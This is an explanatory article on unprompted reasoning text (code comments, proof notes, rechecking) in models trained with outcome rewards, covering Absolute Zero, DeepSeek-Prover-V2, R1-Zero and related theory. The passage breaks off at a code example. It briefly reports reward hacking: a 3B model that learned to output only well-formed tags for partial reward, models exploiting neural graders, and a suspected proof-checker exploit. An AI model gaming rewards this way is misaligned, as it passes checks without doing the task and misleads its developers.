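# Unprompted reasoning in language models trained with outcome rewards: comments, plans and scratchpads

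## Outcome rewards, reasoning traces and what counts as unprompted

Large language models are programs that continue text. Since about 2022, developers have trained some of them further by giving them problems with checkable answers and scoring only the result, such as a correct number, a program that passes its tests, or a formal proof that a proof checker accepts. These models often also write plans, running notes and comments that earn no score, sometimes without being asked. This raises the questions of where the extra text comes from and whether the result depends on it.

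*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example. The model received some input-output pairs with a short description, and had to write a Python function that reproduced those pairs and others it had not seen. It earned the full reward only if every output matched when the function was run. The model wrote a function that processes a list of numbers, and labelled its blocks with comments numbered from Step 1 to Step 7. The steps include filtering out the even numbers, adding up the remaining odd ones and reversing their order. Python ignores comments when it runs a program, so deleting all seven would not change the function's outputs or the model's reward.

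### What the reward covers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling routine draws one of them, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces comments, code and final answers, and each token can shift the probabilities of later tokens. A base model has been trained only to predict text. A rollout is one complete response that developers sample from the model during training. They usually sample several for each question; DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16.

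One way to teach a base model to solve problems is to show it worked solutions. In supervised fine-tuning each training item holds a question $x$, a demonstrated chain of steps $c^*$ and an answer $y^*$, and training raises the probability of the whole demonstration, steps included, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(c^*, y^* \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training on an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final result, needs no demonstrated steps. The model samples its own steps $c$ and its own result $y$, and a rule compares $y$ with the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward. With the steps set out separately it reads

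$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D,\;(c,y)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(y,y^*)\,].$$

The steps $c$ appear under the expectation, because the model samples them on its way to $y$. They do not appear inside $r$. If $r$ is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, the objective for a single question becomes

$$\sum_c \pi_\theta(c\mid x)\;P_\theta(\text{right result}\mid x, c),$$

so a given set of steps counts for exactly as much as the chance of a right result after it. Comments scattered through a program make the split less tidy, since some code precedes them, but the reward still depends only on what the program does when it runs. Two programs that pass the tests both get a 1, whether one has seven comments and the other has none. A false step costs nothing if the answer still comes out right.

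A process reward, by contrast, scores the intermediate steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For the outcome version, they sampled 96 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned the model on those with the right final answer and repeated the cycle. For one process version, they fine-tuned the same base model on solutions written by people. The two models had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% for the outcome version and 22.3% for the process version. Human annotators then checked the steps of solutions whose final answers were right, and found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the other's. These figures are rough. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if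 both raters had to object and rises to 31.7% if only one did. One would expect the outcome-trained model to make more of these mistakes, because its training selected solutions only by their final answers.

The distinction between the two kinds of supervision can be less clear when a second model does the scoring. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, a model that grades solutions, using only labels for right and wrong final answers. Its grades for individual steps agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it had trained on. Training against such a grader brings back some supervision of the steps, unlike training against a test suite or an exact match on a number.

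### Names for the intermediate text

A reasoning trace is any intermediate text that a model writes while producing a result. Uesato and colleagues use the term to include the final answer as well. The narrower terms differ in where the text appears and who or what uses it.

| Term | Where it stands | What it holds | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Before the answer, often between marker tags | Reasoning in prose | The model, as context for later tokens; the answer checker skips it |
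| Scratchpad | Before the answer, in a marked-off area | Intermediate values in a set layout | The model, which can refer back to the values; people looking for errors |
| Comment | Inside a program or formal proof | Notes on the code around it | The model, as context; human readers; the computer skips it |
| Plan | Ahead of the work it lists, in any of the places above | Steps still to carry out | The model and human readers |

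A comment can also be a plan, as in the seven-step program, because "comment" describes where text appears and "plan" describes what it says. A chain of thought is defined partly by its position before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose the name over "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after the answer, where they cannot have helped to produce it.

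The distinction between a scratchpad and a chain of thought is less clear. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes them by how they manage state, with a scratchpad storing earlier results for later steps to reuse and a chain of thought merely presenting values one after another. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that chains of thought are typically in natural language. Both are differences in layout, since the model has the same access to earlier tokens in either case. Many traces from current models mix prose with columns of stored values.

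### From taught steps to rewarded results

Models learned to write the early scratchpads from demonstrations, so those scratchpads were not unprompted. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and the technique. To train a model to add 29 and 57, the researchers wrote out the school method as the target text: 9 plus 7 is 16, so write 6 and carry 1; then 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 is 8; and the answer, 86, comes last. The printed example also has comments after a hash sign, which they added for human readers and left out of the training text.

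Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums with numbers of one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could add, and larger ones did increasingly well on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained without a scratchpad failed at the task even at the largest size. On polynomials, a scratchpad raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%, and that of a larger model with only four examples in its prompt from 8.8% to 20.1%. The technique depended on having enough demonstrations. When models had to give the output of human-written Python programs after training on only 374 tasks, the scratchpad model got 5% right and the model that answered directly got 10%. Adding execution traces of programs the model had generated raised the scratchpad model's score considerably.

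Wei and colleagues used prompting instead of further training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out, and the largest models they tried more than doubled their scores on GSM8K. The gain appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them. Even the examples soon proved unnecessary. As *A Survey of Large Language Models* notes, the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to start a chain of thought.

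Training on results came next, but it did not immediately remove the prompting. Uesato and colleagues started their outcome-trained model from a prompt with five worked examples, so people had still shown it what a solution looks like. They used final answers to select which of its own solutions it would learn from. By 2025, DeepSeek-AI had made R1-Zero by applying rewards directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. This approach is now called zero-RL.

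### A scale for "unprompted"

Over this history, developers gradually gave models less help, so "unprompted" is best defined as a matter of degree, based on how much the developers did to bring about a given piece of trace text.

1. Demonstrated in training: developers fine-tuned the model on examples that contain such text, as with the addition scratchpads.
2. Asked for in the prompt: an instruction calls for the text, or worked examples in the prompt display it.
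3. Required by a format reward: a rollout scores lower if the text, or the tags that should hold it, are missing.
4. Merely permitted: no demonstration, instruction or reward concerns the text, and the model may write it or leave it out.
5. Discouraged: the prompt forbids the text, or a penalty makes it costly.

Text is strictly unprompted only if it is merely permitted or is discouraged. Several of the conditions can hold at once. For example, a developer may ask for a plan and also reward the model for including the plan's tags. Different parts of one response can also fall at different points on the scale.

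Step 1 covers only examples that developers chose for training after pretraining. Nearly every base model was pretrained on large amounts of commented code and worked mathematics. If that counted as demonstration, all trace text would fall at step 1 and the scale would be no use for telling cases apart. The scale therefore doesn't measure what a model picked up in pretraining, which matters because text can be unprompted on this scale and still be a habit copied from people.

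The word "spontaneous" obscures these distinctions, as does "naturally", which the papers use more often. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward based solely on the correctness of final answers and a model that "naturally developed" its ways of reasoning. But the developers' template instructed R1-Zero to reason before answering, and a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, went to responses that enclosed the reasoning in tags. The developers therefore requested and rewarded a reasoning block (steps 2 and 3). They merely permitted what the model did inside it, such as stopping to recheck an equation (step 4), and "naturally" is a fair word for that part alone. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that comments serving as plans "emerge naturally". Their reward penalizes badly formed responses but has no term for comments, which excludes step 3. Excluding steps 1 and 2 as well requires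 checking the fine-tuning data and the prompts.

### Plans on request

Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, varied the request itself. They trained one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems in five separate runs. Each run had its own standing prompt, a fixed instruction that precedes every question, and its own matching tags. The five prompts asked respectively for reasoning, a plan, code, relevant knowledge and relevant examples. A correct answer earned 0.5, and the other 0.5 went to any response with exactly one well-formed pair of the right tags. In the planning run, neither part of the reward depended directly on the plan's content, so the tags were rewarded (step 3) while the plan inside them was only requested (step 2).

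The model trained with the planning prompt wrote plans. When asked for the number of divisors of 196, it first wrote one line about finding the prime factorisation and another about using the formula for counting divisors. It then carried out both steps and got 9. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science, the untrained model averaged 40.6%. Adding the planning prompt without training lowered the average to 37.9%. Training with that prompt raised it to 45.6%, slightly below the 47.0% from training with a prompt for reasoning.

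It is harder to say how much of the planning came from the request. Taveekitworachai and colleagues used another language model to classify whether each response contained a plan. It found 652 plans for the untrained model, 733 for the untrained model with the planning prompt, and 759 after training with that prompt. Training with the *reasoning* prompt, which never mentions plans, gave 741. These counts support only rough comparisons. The criterion was loose enough that a sentence announcing what the solver will do first could count as a plan, and some of the other counts exceed the 811 questions in the benchmarks, even though the classifier was supposed to give one verdict per response. Still, the base model evidently planned often without being asked, and asking for a plan added little to what training with a different prompt produced.

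The other runs show that a model can use the requested tags without writing the requested content. With the coding prompt, the model often solved the problem in prose and then filled the code tags with a single comment that no Python was necessary. With the examples prompt, it put an ordinary step-by-step solution between the tags, and this run had the highest average of the five, at 47.6%. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved none of the problems on the three mathematics benchmarks after training with the planning prompt, and its responses were only nine tokens long. It had learned to get just the half of the reward given for correct tags, which Taveekitworachai and colleagues class as reward hacking.

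They ask whether models "internalize" the behaviour in the prompt, but they kept each model's standing prompt in front of every question during evaluation. A model that plans while still instructed to plan remains at step 2. An experiment on internalised planning would have to remove the instruction.

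## Recorded cases in code, proofs and mathematics

Three systems published in 2025 wrote text that nobody had asked for. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues built, put plans in the comments of its programs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 put short notes in its formal proofs, and R1-Zero wrote increasingly long answers in which it rechecked its own work. In each case the developers measured some behaviors and noted others without measuring them. For the programs and the proofs, the only evidence is a remark that the model "often" writes comments, which is much weaker than a count.

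### Comments in the Absolute Zero Reasoner's programs

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, one language model both sets problems and solves them, so the training needs no problems written by people. Each problem starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The model invents the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to supply a missing part:

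- Deduction: given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce that output.
- Induction: given some input-output pairs and a short description, it writes the program.

When it sets problems, the model earns more for harder ones, up to a point. It attempts each new problem eight times. If it succeeds in a fraction $\bar r$ of the attempts, the problem earns $1-\bar r$, except that a problem it always solves or never solves earns nothing. When it solves problems, it earns

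$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the result is right,}\\ -0.5 & \text{if the result is wrong but the response is well formed,}\\ -1 & \text{if the response has formatting errors.}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues used the R1-Zero template, which instructs the model to give its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own tags. The induction prompt adds instructions to think through the problem step by step and to revise the function if it fails, along with a suggestion to try it on each pair. The reasoning block is therefore requested (step 2 on the scale), and the penalty of −1 for formatting errors also makes it compulsory (step 3). The prompt specifies the function's name, requires it to return a value and rules out operations such as printing. It does not mention comments, and its sample answer is a two-line function without any.

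The prompts for setting problems are more likely to elicit comments and plans. The instructions for inventing a program include sample code with placeholder comments and tell the model to devise a clear plan before it writes anything. They also include six programs from earlier rounds. Zhao and colleagues removed the comments from the programs that started the collection but left the model's later programs unchanged, so commented programs could reappear as examples. Because the model uses the same parameters for both tasks, it could have picked up a habit of commenting while setting problems and carried it over to solving them. Zhao and colleagues do not report testing this.

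A version of the model with 14 billion parameters, partway through training, wrote the seven-step program described earlier. Given the list [3, 4, 5], the program keeps the odd numbers 3 and 5, multiplies them to get 15, and adds the digits of 15 to get 6. It then adds 6 to every even number in the original list, subtracts 6 from every odd one, and returns [−3, 10, −1]. Two of the seven steps don't affect the result. Step 2 adds up the odd numbers, but no later line uses the sum. Step 3 reverses their order, which doesn't change their product. These steps would be strange in a plan the model had worked out itself, and would make more sense if the task description had listed the same operations and the model had copied them as comments. Zhao and colleagues print the program without the description, so either explanation is possible.

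Another induction answer that they print has no comments in its program. The task was to sort a list of $n$ numbers, multiply the number at position $i$ (counting from zero) by $n-i$, and add up the results, so that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20. In the reasoning before its answer, the model used the wrong multipliers, got 10, and suggested that the outputs in the question might be mistaken. Later it wrongly corrected the output for [5] from 5 to 0. Its program was still right and returns 20 and 5 for these two lists, so the response qualified for the full reward.

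Zhao and colleagues write that the model "usually" uses comments to mix planning with code, and elsewhere that it "often" does. They give no count for the trained models or the base models. The 14-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a base model specialised in code, and human-written code is full of comments. Without a count from before training, readers cannot tell whether the reward increased the commenting.

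When setting problems, the model sometimes used comments to explain what a program did or to think about how to write it. In one case it considered in its comments whether to fill a matrix in a zigzag or a "hill-climbing" pattern, chose hill-climbing, and then wrote code that fills the matrix in a zigzag. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to make the problems harder by removing all comments from them before the model had to solve them. They did not remove comments from the answers. Performance dropped significantly, though they give no figures. They attribute the drop to the loss of hints that had made some otherwise impossible problems solvable. So comments in a problem can probably help a model solve it. Testing whether comments also help a model as it writes its own answer would require blocking them in the induction answers and comparing the scores, and the researchers did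 not publish such a comparison.

Responses from the 7-billion-parameter version became longer during training for all three kinds of problem, most for abduction and only modestly for deduction and induction. The paper attributes the difference to what each task involves. In abduction, the model tries one input after another until the program gives the required output, and every failed attempt adds text. In one example, it tried several inputs that failed before finding that the list [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1 gave the right output.

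This explanation is plausible, but the growth appears only in graphs, and the appendix complicates the explanation. Zhao and colleagues write there that abduction and deduction answers tend to be shorter than induction answers, and they offer the same trial-and-error explanation. Abduction answers could still have grown the most if they started out short. The lengths are for whole responses, so they can't show whether the programs gained any comments.

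The clearest measurements are of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter coding version improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on average across six mathematics benchmarks, although it had trained only on programming problems. This gain is good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show which part of the model's text caused the improvement.

An independent reproduction doesn't settle the question about comments either, because its model had no programs to comment. Wingard and two teammates replaced the Python functions with problems in modular arithmetic and used a 3-billion-parameter model. They spent about five days on the reproduction as their final project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 epochs, but the model kept losing reward for badly formatted solutions. Around step 180 it learned to format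 the problems it set, and its accuracy on the held-out problems fell at the same time. Wingard suspects that accuracy would have recovered in a longer run.

### Notes inside DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comments from a much larger model, and Zhao and colleagues cite them as a parallel to their own finding. The model writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. In Lean, two hyphens mark the rest of a line as a comment.

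The model comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, and each size has two modes. In chain-of-thought (CoT) mode, the prompt includes an instruction to write a detailed proof plan before the code. In non-CoT mode, it contains only a theorem and an instruction to complete the Lean code. Ren and colleagues noticed that the larger model often inserts short comments into its proofs even in non-CoT mode, and that these "resemble implicit reasoning steps".

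Their example is a problem from the 1963 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that

$$\cos\frac{\pi}{7}-\cos\frac{2\pi}{7}+\cos\frac{3\pi}{7}=\frac12.$$

If $c = \cos(\pi/7)$, the double- and triple-angle formulas turn the left side of $\cos(\pi/7)-\cos(2\pi/7)+\cos(3\pi/7)=½$ into $c-(2c^2-1)+(4c^3-3c)$. Rearranging the equation gives $8c^3-4c^2-4c+1=0$, so proving this cubic is enough. The model's proof takes this route and includes about ten comments. Just before expanding $\cos(3\pi/7)$, the model wrote "Use the triple angle identity for cosine", which accurately describes that step. A later comment mentions using the quadratic equation, but the equation that follows is the cubic. A comment about using "the polynomial equation" to find the sum of cosines appears four times, the last just above the single command that ends the proof. Some of these comments could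 have guided the next line of code, but the repeated ones look more like a habit.

Ren and colleagues found the comments while investigating why the larger model's non-CoT proofs were longer than the smaller model's. The table gives their figures for length and success. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, many from school competitions, and PutnamBench has 658 from an undergraduate competition. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt passes the checker.

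| Size and mode | Average tokens (miniF2F) | MiniF2F, 1 attempt | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 8,192 attempts | PutnamBench problems solved, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, non-CoT | 443 | 55.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% | 23 |
| 671B, non-CoT | 762 | 59.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% | 16 |
| 7B, CoT | 4,489 | 58.6% | 75.6% | 82.0% | 11 |
| 671B, CoT | 6,752 | 61.9% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 49 |

In the non-CoT mode, the larger model wrote 319 more tokens per proof than the smaller one. Some of these tokens are comments, but the larger model may also write longer proofs, and Ren and colleagues did not count the two separately. They also did not compare commented proofs with uncommented ones, so the larger model's lead of four percentage points on a single attempt could come from its size alone.

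The evidence for requested plans is stronger because the same model was tested both with and without them. Requesting a plan made the larger model's responses about nine times as long. It raised the pass rate on a single attempt by 2.4 points, which is small relative to the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 1.5 points both with and without a plan). With 32 attempts, the gain was 8.6 points.

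On PutnamBench, the smaller model did better without a plan. It solved 23 problems in the non-CoT mode and 11 in the CoT mode, and 13 of its solutions were to problems that the larger model had failed to solve. Ren and colleagues found that it often used Cardinal.toNat and Cardinal.natCast_inj, two items from Lean's library that deal with the sizes of sets, while the larger model did not use them. They call this "skill discovery by reinforcement learning", although their own account of the training assigns the reinforcement learning stage to the CoT mode. I would be wary of the result

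 until someone has rechecked these proofs in another version of Lean, because the reward required only that the checker accept a proof, and a trick that lets a small model overtake a much larger one could be a flaw in the checker. If the proofs hold up, they show that on some problems knowing the right technique is worth more than writing a plan.

The reward may have contributed little to the comments. Ren and colleagues first trained a non-CoT prover by expert iteration, in which the current model attempts unsolved problems, Lean checks the attempts, and the proofs that pass join the training data for the next model. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general-purpose base model with 671 billion parameters, on these non-CoT proofs and several hundred worked examples with reasoning. To make the worked examples, they had DeepSeek-V3 write a plan in prose and split a hard theorem into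 smaller lemmas, used a 7-billion-parameter prover to prove each lemma, and placed the assembled proof after the plan.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each theorem, and each proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Early in this stage, Ren and colleagues also penalised proofs that left out lemmas from the plan, so the reward did not depend on the outcome alone. The smaller model started from a different base model, which the team had built for an earlier prover. It was trained on the larger model's rollouts and the expert-iteration proofs, and then went through the same reinforcement learning stage.

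The comments could have come from several sources. Expert iteration keeps any proof that Lean accepts, and Lean ignores comments, so commented proofs could have entered the fine-tuning data. Ren and colleagues describe those proofs as code without intermediate reasoning steps, but they do not mention removing comments. If comments stayed in, the model learned them from demonstrations (step 1). The CoT examples could also have influenced the comments, because the model uses the same parameters in both modes. The CoT proof that Ren and colleagues print also has comments in its code, including labels for the separate cases.

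Ren and colleagues suggest that high-capacity models may express intermediate reasoning without being prompted to. But their two models differ in both size and pretraining, so the comparison can't show whether capacity is responsible. Counting the comments in the expert-iteration proofs would be an easy first step in separating these explanations.

### Longer answers and rechecking in R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from the same base model as the larger prover but was not fine-tuned on worked examples, which makes it a clearer case of unprompted reasoning. Its accuracy reward came from fixed rules in mathematics and test cases in programming. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural network graders for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

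DeepSeek-AI trained the model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, and tracked its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with numerical answers. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The first version, from January 2025, gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, but the same majority-vote figure. Nature Asia's press release for the version published in *Nature* also gives 77.9%.

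Responses to the training questions grew steadily longer over the same period. DeepSeek-AI attribute this growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation "rather than external modifications", but they also raised the limit on response length during training, which partly contradicts this claim. They cut responses off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that, and they report that both accuracy and length jumped at that step as a result. A response cut off before its final answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably been holding the length down. The model wrote more without being instructed to, but the developers' limit affected how much more.

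DeepSeek-AI also report that the model increasingly reflected on its work and explored alternative solutions. As evidence they plot how often certain words appear during training, and they describe a sudden increase in the word "wait". Their best-known example is a response to a question about the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x, \qquad a>1.$$

The model squared both sides, isolated the remaining root and squared again, which gave $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment", and started again from the original equation. The new attempt begins with the same squaring, and the printed excerpt stops before any error or answer appears, so it is unclear whether starting again helped.

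The word counts have the same weakness, since "wait" can come before a real correction or before a repetition of the same algebra. But unlike the remarks about comments in programs and proofs, they show how the text changes during training. Researchers dispute whether the behaviour was new or already present in the base model.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek-AI toned down its human-like descriptions of the model in response to peer review. The revised text still refers to "thinking time" and to the model's "aha moment", but the measurements behind these phrases are token counts and word frequencies.

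R1-Zero is easy to confuse with DeepSeek-R1, the model DeepSeek-AI made for general use. Before R1's reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned it on thousands of examples with conversational reasoning, partly because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. Reasoning in R1's style is therefore demonstrated text (step 1), so examples from R1 can't show what a reward produces by itself.

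### The cases on the five-step scale

None of the three cases reaches step 5, because no developer forbade or penalized the text. Each system produced both text that developers requested and text that they only permitted, so the table separates the two.

| Text | Place on the scale | Reason | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner: reasoning before the answer | 2 and 3 | The prompt asks for it, and formatting errors cost reward | Response length during training, by task type |
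| Absolute Zero Reasoner: comments in induction answers | 4 | The solver's prompt does not mention comments, though prompts for setting problems contain some | Nothing specific to comments |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2: plans in CoT mode | 1 and 2 | Fine-tuning examples contain plans, and the prompt asks for one | Length and pass rates with and without a plan |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2: comments in non-CoT mode | 4, or 1 if the fine-tuning proofs had comments | The prompt asks only for completed code | Total length, with no count of comments |
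| R1-Zero: reasoning block | 2 and 3 | The template asks for it, and the format reward covers its tags | Response length during training |
| R1-Zero: rechecking inside the block | 4 | No example, instruction or reward concerns it | Frequency of words such as "wait" during training |

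## Why writing steps down can make the result more likely to be right

None of the developers in the recorded cases tested whether the comments or the rechecking helped the model succeed, but there are general reasons to expect that written steps can help. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it produces a token, and writing more tokens lets it do more. Written steps can also connect facts that rarely appear together in the training text.

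### A fixed number of layers per token

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in numbers from earlier positions, and a small network then processes the mixture. Within one pass, information only moves up the stack, so a model with $L$ layers can't carry out a calculation that needs more than $L$ layers in a row. A longer question adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

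Writing gets around this limit because each token the model produces becomes input to the next pass, so after $T$ tokens an intermediate result can have gone through $T$ passes. A token holds far less information than the numbers that produced it, but it can hold a carried digit or the name of a city.

Suppose a model has to track the order of five cups in a row through a long list of moves. If it writes down the order after each move, it only has to work out each new order from the last one. Without notes, it has to combine all the moves within its $L$ layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a version of this problem with 60 possible arrangements. Four-layer models that wrote down every arrangement were right every time, on sequences of up to 128 moves. Models that wrote no notes could follow only about the first 8 moves of a long sequence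 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. They failed beyond that even though their training had given them the correct arrangement as a target at every position.

He and colleagues also trained models to write the arrangement only after every few moves, and these models did no better than guessing. The number of layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a four-layer model could follow about 30 moves in one pass. Sparse notes may be harder to learn from.

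A model can also do more sequential computation without writing more text. In *Turbo Connection*, Tang and Lu (2026) added connections that carry information from the higher layers at one token to the lower layers at the next. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B to say whether a string of up to 70 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The ordinary model reached 53.78% accuracy, and the modified one reached 100% without writing any steps. This suggests that part of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from the extra sequential computation, whatever words it uses.

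### The formal results and their assumptions

Theorists make the limit precise by comparing one pass through a transformer with a circuit of logic gates. The relevant class, $\mathrm{TC}^0$, contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows at most polynomially. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs.

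Circuits of this kind can count, multiply, add up long lists of numbers and determine whether a string has an odd number of ones. They probably can't compute where the five cups end up after an arbitrarily long list of moves, or determine whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. These limits depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is smaller than certain other classes.

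Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they work out how much intermediate tokens add to what a transformer can solve, for an input of length $n$.

| Number of intermediate tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
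| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, including the cups, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A few extra tokens therefore add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number would help. Their upper limits assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results in the last two rows also assume idealised attention, which gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest. They also require a slightly modified way of rescaling the numbers between layers.

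*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that precision stays constant and that the model rounds after every operation, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in $\mathrm{AC}^0$, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and can't tell whether a long string has an odd or even number of 1s. With $T$ steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

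In their proof, the transformer writes one token per gate. Each position's encoding specifies the next gate and where its inputs are. Attention fetches those inputs, the small network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as a token for later gates to use. This proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. The proof also allows a different transformer for each input length.

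The construction shows why the content of the tokens matters. Wei and colleagues had found that prompting a model to write a row of dots before its answer worked no better than having it answer directly, and Li and colleagues explain this with their theory. Dots that are the same whatever the question can't carry a result from one pass to the next, but they let the model compute at more positions in parallel, which can help with problems that need few steps in sequence.

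Steps could also help because training on worked solutions gives a model more information than training on answers alone. Li and colleagues controlled for this by giving some models the correct partial results as training targets without letting them write those results down. On a version of the cups problem, models without written steps mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing among five options, while models with written steps solved it. On addition modulo 7, which is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, even shallow models did well without written steps unless the sequences were long.

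The extra information in worked solutions can still reduce the number of training examples needed. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves that, for a broad family of learners, this number doesn't grow with the length of the chain if the examples show every step. If they show only the answer, it can grow in proportion to the length. An outcome reward doesn't show the steps, so it can't provide this advantage.

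### Joining facts that never appeared together

Written steps also help with questions that need only two lookups, so sequential depth can't explain every benefit. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but may not mention the city's climate, which is described on the page about Paris. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, it can then describe the climate of Paris, which its training text covered well.

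Suppose that $A$ tells us about $C$ only through $B$. Then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A).$$

A model that has often seen $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$ can estimate both factors on the right, even if it has never seen $A$ with $C$.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through intermediate variables reduces bias when the variables form a chain and only neighbours appear together in training. They assume an idealised learner whose estimates are pulled slightly toward giving every value the same probability. For two variables that never appeared together, the learner's direct estimate is this uniform guess. Going through the variables in between instead gives a mixture of the true probability, with weight $\lambda$, and the uniform guess, with weight $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The squared bias is then $(1-\lambda)^2$ times that of the direct estimate.

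They then trained small transformers on samples from ten networks, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1. A sample began with the name of a target variable, listed some variables with their values, and ended with the target's value. For each network, they kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from appearing together in training. They later gave the model one variable from such a pair and measured how well it predicted the other.

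When the training samples came from small neighbourhoods of the network, the model predicted better if it wrote other variables first. Writing irrelevant variables didn't help. Writing variables first also gave little or no gain when each sample covered nearly the whole network, or when the neighbourhoods came from a different network and so grouped unrelated variables. If two variables had appeared together in local samples, the model could already predict one from the other almost perfectly without writing others first.

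In one condition, the model had to choose which variables to write before the target. After local training, it chose a set that captured the whole connection between the two variables 70% of the time, compared with 34% after training on the wrong neighbourhoods. It had received no reward for this and wrote other variables first because its training samples did the same, so useful intermediate text can come from the form of the training data alone. These results are averages over ten samples per question, and the stepwise estimates were much noisier with fewer samples.

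Larger models have a similar problem with facts they learned separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that four models, including GPT-4o, perfectly recalled each of the invented facts they had been fine-tuned on, but performed at chance level when they had to combine two facts and answer directly. They did well when they wrote out the steps.

Two lookups should fit easily within the layers of such models, but the order of the layers may matter. Tang and Lu describe an experiment by Biran and colleagues in which copying information from a higher layer back into a lower one corrected some failures of this kind. Writing down the first answer has a similar effect, because it makes that answer available to the lowest layer. The statistical and computational explanations may therefore overlap.

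### A comment before the code and a comment after it

Python ignores comments, but the model reads them when it writes the next line. A comment can therefore change the code that comes after it, but not the code already there.

Take a function that counts the multiples of $k$ from $a$ to $b$, including both ends. The answer is the number of multiples up to $b$ minus the number up to $a-1$. Suppose the model writes the comment first:

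```python
def count_multiples(a, b, k):
    # multiples up to b, minus multiples up to a - 1
    return b // k - (a - 1) // k
```

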